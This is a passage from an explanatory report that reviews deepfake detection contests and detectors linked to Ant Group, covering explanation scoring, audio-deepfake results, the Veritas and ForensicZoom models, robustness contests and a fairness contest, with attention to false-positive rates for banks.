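In the 2026 contest, entrants' systems also had to explain their verdicts in words. For each image, a system had to give a verdict, a box around the forged area and a description of the visible traces of forgery. The rules from IJCAI describe a set of more than 100,000 DDL images with reference descriptions made with Qwen3-VL, an Alibaba model that takes images and text and answers in text.

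The first round combined three scores: accuracy for the verdict, IoU for the location, and BERTScore for the text. BERTScore uses a language model to represent each word in context as a list of numbers, then matches the words in one text with the most similar words in the other, so a paraphrase can score well. But it compares the entrant's text only with the reference text, not with the image. If Qwen3-VL's text wrongly cited a jawline as a sign of forgery, an entrant would score higher for repeating the error.

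The ten best teams went on to a second round, scored on eight criteria whose weights add up to 100. Several of these test whether the text matches the image. An explanation loses points if it describes glasses on someone who isn't wearing any, guesses which software made the fake, or describes the left eye when the box is around the chin. The criterion with the largest weight, 20, requires a correct verdict and an explanation "faithful" to that verdict.

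In this contest, "faithful" means only that the explanation supports the verdict. A detector could spot a fake from noise too faint for a human to see, and a separate language model could then write a plausible paragraph about the jawline. If the jawline did look odd, that paragraph could earn full marks even though the detector hadn't used the jawline to reach its decision.

Some systems already work in much this way. One was entered in a separate contest, run by universities in Australia and the United Arab Emirates, which Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026) describe in *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge*. *MSU Team at the Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026* (2026) presents the entry, in which a forensic detector classifies the image as real or fake and Qwen3-VL writes an explanation to go with that label. The entry scored 0.935 for detection and 0.557 for explanation.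 The scales differ, so the gap does not prove that explaining is harder, but detecting fakes well clearly did not guarantee a good explanation.

A better test would change the evidence a detector cites and check whether its verdict changes. If a detector flags the jawline, the organisers could restore the original jawline and check whether the detector now scores the face as less likely to be fake. DDL's masks should make such tests fairly easy. At the same conference, a contest on gearbox faults ranked its qualifying entries by the faithfulness and stability of their explanations, according to IJCAI's *Competitions*.

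Another criterion in the deepfake contest deducts points for words such as "possibly" and "seems" when an entrant describes visual evidence. This discourages vagueness, but it also rewards confident wording when the evidence is faint. A bank employee deciding whether to refuse a customer would find it more useful to know that the evidence is uncertain.

The test period ended on 8 June 2026, and the organisers planned to present results at the conference in August. No scores appear to be public, so there is no way to tell how well the explanations did, even by the contest's own measures.

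### Fake voices

Ant's other contest series, the Global AI Defense Challenge, started in 2024 without a voice track. Its first edition covered harmful output from image generators and forged financial documents, with over a million fake credentials as data, according to PR Newswire's *The Global AI Defense Challenge 2024 Launched with Over $75,000 in Prizes* (2024). The 2025 edition replaced these topics with identity checks by image, video and speech. Each had a generation side, where teams made fakes, and a detection side, where teams tried to catch them. Ant calls this a "closed-loop" contest in its launch release on Business Wire. If the organisers tested the detectors on the generation teams' fakes, the format would be closer to real fraud than a fixed dataset. The release came out before the contest, so it has no results.

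Results on voice come from AT-ADD, a contest on "all-type audio deepfake detection" at the ACM Multimedia conference in November 2026. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2026) confirm Ant's involvement in *AT-ADD*. Most of the organisers belong to the Communication University of China or to Ant Group's Machine Intelligence department, and two belong to both. In a shorter summary, Xie and colleagues acknowledge support from Ant's research internship programme.

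The speech track used genuine recordings of 11,299 people, made on devices including phones, smart glasses and car systems. The organisers altered some of the clips, for instance by changing their speed or volume. All the fakes in the final test came from methods or replay conditions absent from the training data. A second track added environmental sounds, singing and music, and detectors were not given the type of sound in each clip.

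The contest ranked teams by Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, real and fake. Each F1 score combines precision (the share of items given that label that are labeled correctly) with recall (the share of items in that class that the detector finds).

| Track | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 76.7% | 90.7% |
| All types of audio | 79.5% | 96.1% |

The best speech baseline scored 99.7% on the development data but 23 points lower on new generators and recording conditions. WaveShield, the winning team, recovered much of that loss. It averaged three detectors trained on recordings with added noise, echo, compression and simulated replay through a loudspeaker.

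The remaining misses were concentrated in a few places. On average, the top five speech systems caught only 73% of the fakes made with BigVGAN, a 2022 program that turns a description of sound frequencies into audible speech. The newest generators are evidently not always the hardest to detect. The survey *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) calls detecting fakes from unseen methods the hardest problem in the field, even when those methods don't produce good speech.

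Fakes replayed through a loudspeaker were the next hardest, with averages of 83% and 87% in two sets of recordings. Under the contest's rules, a replayed recording of genuine speech counts as real. A thief who played a stolen recording of a customer to a bank would therefore pass a perfect AT-ADD detector, just as an injected video of the real customer would pass a perfect face detector.

The false alarms are more worrying. On one collection of genuine speech, recorded with several kinds of device, the second-placed team wrongly rejected 20% of clips and the fifth-placed team 83%. This matters to a bank because it can't choose which phones its customers use. The top five did much better on four of the other five collections, so these figures are not their overall false positive rates.

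Even the winner, which scored 90.7%, could have had a false positive rate too high for a bank. Fakes outnumbered genuine clips by about six to one in the speech test. At that ratio, a detector that correctly classified 95% of the fakes and 95% of the genuine clips would have a Macro-F1 of about 90.5%. Its false positive rate would be 5%, at least fifty times what the 2024 organisers considered acceptable.

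WaveShield's real balance between misses and false alarms may be different, and a stricter threshold might suit a bank better. Nobody can check this from the results, because entrants labelled each clip only as real or fake and did not submit a score. The 2024 organisers had collected scores, so they could compare detectors at a fixed false positive rate. Xie and colleagues recommend that future contests collect scores again.

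## What the detectors of Ant's researchers can do

Researchers at Ant Group and Ant International have also built their own detectors. A bank would want a detector to work on new kinds of fakes and on damaged images, and to work equally well for all groups of people. Published papers and outside contests give some evidence on each of these points.

### Veritas: reasoning before the verdict

In *VERITAS*, Tan, Lan and colleagues (2025), a team mainly from Ant Group and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describe a detector that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Veritas is built on InternVL3-8B, which, like Qwen3-VL, is a multimodal model that takes images as well as text. Without further training, InternVL3-8B averaged 58% on the team's tests, where guessing would get about 50%.

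To train and test Veritas, the team assembled HydraFake, a dataset of 50,000 genuine and 50,000 fake face images. The 48,000 training images include only three kinds of forgery: swapped faces, faces animated with someone else's movements, and entirely invented faces. The team uses the other 52,000 images to test detectors at four levels.

| Level | What differs from the training images | Veritas | Best other detector |
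|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources | Only the people | 97.3% | 94.7% |
| New models | The programs that made the fakes | 98.6% | 93.8% |
| New kinds of forgery | The type of change, such as new lighting or a new hairstyle | 90.3% | 86.6% |
| New domains | The sources of both genuine and fake images, including social media | 82.2% | 74.7% |

Veritas averaged 90.7% accuracy, against 84.7% for the next best detector, Co-SPY. That average counts familiar sources as one test and each of the other three levels as six tests. The plain mean of Veritas's accuracy on the four levels is 92.1%. The comparison with Co-SPY is reasonably fair, because the team trained Co-SPY on HydraFake too.

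Training began with 36,000 worked examples written by other AI models. For the fakes, three models voted on the most obvious flaws, one of them described these in detail, and a language model turned the description into a line of reasoning. Each example gives a first impression, evidence and a conclusion. Examples for harder images may also include a plan of what to check, or a "self-reflection" on whether the first impression was right.

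The researchers then trained the model on about 3,000 pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair about the same image. Human experts wrote the better answer. The model wrote the worse one, which either gave the wrong verdict or reached the right one with vague reasoning. This training made the model more likely to give answers like the experts'.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. The model wrote four answers for each of 9,000 images, and the main part of the reward worked like this:

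| The answer contains | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Neither planning nor self-reflection | 1 | 0 |
| Planning only | 2 | −0.5 |
| Self-reflection, with or without planning | 2 | −1 |

The training software compares each answer's score with the average for its image. If the four answers score 2, 1, 0 and −1, the average is 0.5, so the first two become more likely and the last two less likely. A right answer could also get a bonus if another AI model judged that its self-reflection added something new.

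This reward encourages self-reflection even when it doesn't help. Not counting the bonus, a model that is right 90% of the time receives an average reward of 0.9 per image without self-reflection and 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 with it, even if the self-reflection never changes a verdict. The presence of self-reflection in Veritas's answers is therefore weak evidence that it helps.

The team's ablations, experiments that leave out part of a method, provide better evidence. The team left the training on pairs of answers out of all four versions below.

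| Version | Familiar sources | New kinds of forgery | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 97.8% | 73.0% | 69.5% |
| Verdict first, then an explanation | 96.3% | 79.0% | 76.8% |
| Free-form reasoning, then the verdict | 96.2% | 81.2% | 76.8% |
| Structured reasoning, then the verdict | 96.9% | 87.4% | 80.1% |

Reasoning did not help on familiar sources, where the version that gave only a verdict did slightly better. On new kinds of forgery, structured reasoning added more than 14 points. Part of that gain probably came from simply training on explanations, since the version that explained its verdict afterwards also improved. Self-reflection also seems to help on new kinds of forgery, since removing it alone from the structured version lowered the score by 4.9 points.

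Veritas produces its reasoning before its verdict, so the reasoning can change the verdict, unlike in the contest entries where a second model explains a finished verdict. The flaws listed in that reasoning, such as a crooked eyebrow, may still not be the ones that determined the verdict.

### Which mistakes Veritas makes

Tan and colleagues do not report a TPR at a fixed low FPR, but their appendix gives precision and recall. Recall here is the same as the TPR. Because the tests contain about as many genuine images as fakes, precision and recall are enough to work out the FPR at the one threshold the team used.

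Veritas did worst on fakes from DeepFaceLab, the free face-swapping program. It caught all of them, but only 54.7% of the images it flagged were fake, so it also flagged about 83% of the genuine ones. On FFIW, an older collection of faces from videos, the FPR was about 26%. In all twelve tests of new models and new kinds of forgery, the genuine photographs came from familiar collections and the FPR was below 1.5%. Most errors in those tests were missed fakes. For example, Veritas missed nearly half of the faces with altered lighting.

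New fakes therefore led mainly to misses, while new genuine photographs led to false alarms. The false alarms would worry a bank more, because its customers' selfies would be new to Veritas. Tan and colleagues attribute the problem to low resolution, which hides details the reasoning depends on. More varied training images may not fix it. When the team added images from another dataset to the last stage of training, accuracy rose from 90.3% to 94.1% on new kinds of forgery, but only from 82.2% to 82.4% on new domains. The obvious next step would be to train on a bank's own genuine selfies.

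Veritas is also slow. A prototype took 22 to 54 seconds to process eight images on one chip with roughly half the computing power of an Nvidia A100. A customer opening an account might accept that wait, but running the check at every login would be expensive.

### A detector trained on real identity checks

Alibaba, a separate company, has published the kind of figure missing for Veritas. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *ForensicZoom* that their detector caught 97.3% of AI forgeries at a false positive rate of 0.1%, using data from a working identity-check service. In a million checks that include 1,000 attacks, it would catch 973 attacks and stop about 1,000 honest customers, so roughly half of its alarms would be right. For the winner of Ant's 2024 audio-video contest, facing unseen forgeries, the share of correct alarms was one in 65.

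ForensicZoom is a multimodal model too. It first examines a small version of the face, 256 pixels across, and can then zoom in on a suspicious area before deciding. During training, a correct verdict earned 1 point without zooming and 0.5 with zooming, while missing a fake without zooming carried a 2-point penalty. After training, the model zoomed in on about 17% of images. On the hardest images, zooming raised the TPR from 78.2% to 93.6%.

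These results don't show that Alibaba's detector is better than Veritas. Veritas also scored 97.3% on familiar sources, but that figure is an accuracy, not a TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. The data differ even more. Zhou and colleagues collected theirs between April and December 2025 and divided them by user, so the same kinds of forgery could appear in both training and testing. The genuine photographs all came from the same service, so ForensicZoom didn't face the change of domain that caused Veritas's false alarms. The data also include behavioural signals, such as how long a person took to capture the image and how often they tried again, while HydraFake has only images.

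XceptionNet, an older image-recognition network from 2017, caught 89.2% of the AI forgeries in the same data at the same FPR, which suggests how much this familiarity helps. ForensicZoom misses about a quarter as many, which is a real improvement, but XceptionNet's score was already high. Comparing ForensicZoom with Veritas would require running both on the same images, with some forgery methods kept out of training. HydraFake would be the more practical choice because Alibaba's data are private.

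The Alibaba result may still be relevant to a bank despite the familiar data, because the bank has its own customers' photographs to train on and many attackers reuse old methods. It is a weaker guide to how well a detector would work in the first weeks of a new method, before the bank has any examples of it.

### Damaged images

Phones and apps compress and resize photographs, which can erase the faint traces that detectors rely on. Veritas remained fairly accurate on damaged images, although the team had not trained it on them. Heavy JPEG compression lowered its average accuracy from 90.7% to 87.4%, and strong blur lowered it to 84.3%.

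Two contests in 2026 were harder tests. Outside organisers ran both as part of NTIRE, a workshop at the computer vision conference CVPR. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger one, which covered pictures of all sorts, not only faces. The fakes came from 42 programs that generate images from text. The organisers damaged half of the test images with one to five successive changes, such as compression, noise, cropping and attacks designed to erase watermarks, and ranked the teams by AUC on that half. The contest had 511 registered participants, and 20 teams submitted valid final entries.

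| Team | Rank | AUC, undamaged | AUC, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICV (Ant Group) | 1 | 0.9974 | 0.9723 |
| Ant International | 2 | 0.9972 | 0.9721 |
| TeleAI-TeleGuard | 3 | 0.9786 | 0.9251 |
| Shallow Real | 9 | 0.9953 | 0.8336 |

Ant's two teams were effectively tied. MICV won by 0.0002, and Ant International was slightly ahead on the hidden part of the test. Both were well ahead of third place. Shallow Real's scores show why the organisers tested damaged images. Its detector was nearly perfect on clean images, but on damaged ones it rated a genuine image as more suspicious than a fake in about one pair in six. Even MICV made about ten times as many of these errors on damaged images as on clean ones.

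Three of MICV's four members had worked on Veritas, but for this contest the team combined six copies of DINOv3 instead of using a reasoning model. DINOv3 is a vision model from Meta that had learned general visual features from a huge collection of images. The team trained the copies on millions of pictures, which it damaged in increasingly complicated ways, and averaged their results. Ant International used two much larger DINOv3 models, with 7 billion parameters each. One worked at high resolution and trained only on damaged images, while the other worked at lower resolution and trained on clean images as well. Together they used 78 gigabytes of memory and processed 2.2 images a second on an A100 GPU.

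The contest was a weaker test of unseen forgeries than it looks, because teams could add their own training data. The organisers left the newest generators out of the data they supplied, but MICV, for example, trained on images from Google's Nano Banana Pro, one of the generators in the public test. Collecting fakes from every new generator is sensible, and a bank's supplier should do the same. But MICV's score of 0.9723 does not measure how its detector would handle a generator the team had not thought to include.

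*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes the other contest, which is closer to a bank's problem. It used only images of faces, and every fake was a swapped or animated face. The organisers supplied just 1,000 training images and allowed other public data. Teams had 24 hours and a single attempt at a public test of 1,000 images. The organisers then ran the leading detectors on another 1,000 images, with one more forgery method and two more unusual kinds of damage.

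Ant International had the highest AUC on the public test, 0.9234, but fell to 0.8691 on the private test and finished third. ShallowReal won, with its AUC falling only from 0.9218 to 0.9168, and INTSIG came second with 0.8824. On a test of this size, INTSIG's lead over Ant International could be luck, but ShallowReal's lead is too large for that. The organisers saw no sign that anyone had tuned a detector to the public test, so Ant International's score more likely fell because its detector was less accurate on the added forgery method and damage.

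Its method again combined two DINOv3 models, one for the whole face and one for small suspicious areas. Part of the training data came from the genuine images in DDL, the dataset behind Ant's 2025 contest. The team also blended DDL images with altered copies of themselves, which leaves seams like those of a face swap. This is a way to avoid learning the quirks of one forgery program. Hopf and colleagues list Ant International's system at 7 billion parameters and ShallowReal's at 600 million, so size was evidently not decisive.

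An AUC of 0.8691 means that the detector ranked about one in eight pairs of real and fake pictures the wrong way round, compared with one in 36 for Ant's teams on damaged images in the other contest. The two tests used different damage, so the gap has no single cause, but swapped faces are probably harder to detect because most of the picture is genuine and blur or compression can hide the seam. Unlike the contestants, a bank can reject a poor photograph and ask for another, which would be wise because an attacker may have damaged the picture on purpose.

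### Equal treatment

A detector with a low overall FPR can still stop honest people from one group far more often than others. Studies have found higher FPRs for people with darker skin, according to *Fairness or folly?* (2026), a TranSpread press release about a contest on fairness in detecting AI-generated faces. Ant International won the contest, which was part of NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference. The contest's organisers came from Purdue University, the University at Buffalo, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and elsewhere. Its dataset, AI-Face, has over 1.2 million fake faces from 37 generation methods and 400,000 real ones.

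The organisers compared six groups, defined by gender and skin tone, on four measures:

- **Demographic parity** compares the share of images that the detector flags in each group.
- **Equalized odds** compares the groups' TPRs and FPRs.
- **Max equalized odds** takes the largest of those gaps.
- **Overall accuracy equality** compares accuracy.

A gap of zero is perfect on each measure. If the false positive rate were 1% for one group and 3% for another, honest people in the second group would be three times as likely to be wrongly refused.

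The top-ranked entry left out some training data to reduce noise. It combined two image-recognition networks, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet, in a "mixture of experts", a design that draws on several specialised networks. It also scored several altered copies of each image and kept the highest score.

According to the same press release, the top two teams achieved near-perfect fairness by classifying every image as fake. This removes the gaps between groups on all four measures, because every group has a TPR of 100%, an FPR of 100% and, if half of its images are fake, an accuracy of 50%. TranSpread does not name the teams, but if its ranking is the one that Ant International topped, Ant's winning detector rejected every genuine face at the contest's threshold.

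The winning method may explain this result. It keeps the highest of several scores, which pushes all the scores up, and the contest fixed the threshold at 0.5. If the fakes still scored higher than the genuine faces, a higher threshold might have produced a useful detector. The press release gives no AUC, so there is no way to tell.

The remaining gaps between groups were thus close to zero, but a program that did not use the image at all would have had gaps just as small. The organisers now recommend that teams report fairness and accuracy together at several settings. A more direct test for a bank would set the overall FPR at 0.1% and compare the six groups' rates of false alarms and missed fakes. This would require many genuine photographs, because even 10,000 from one group would produce only about ten false alarms, too few to tell reliably whether another group's rate was twice as high.
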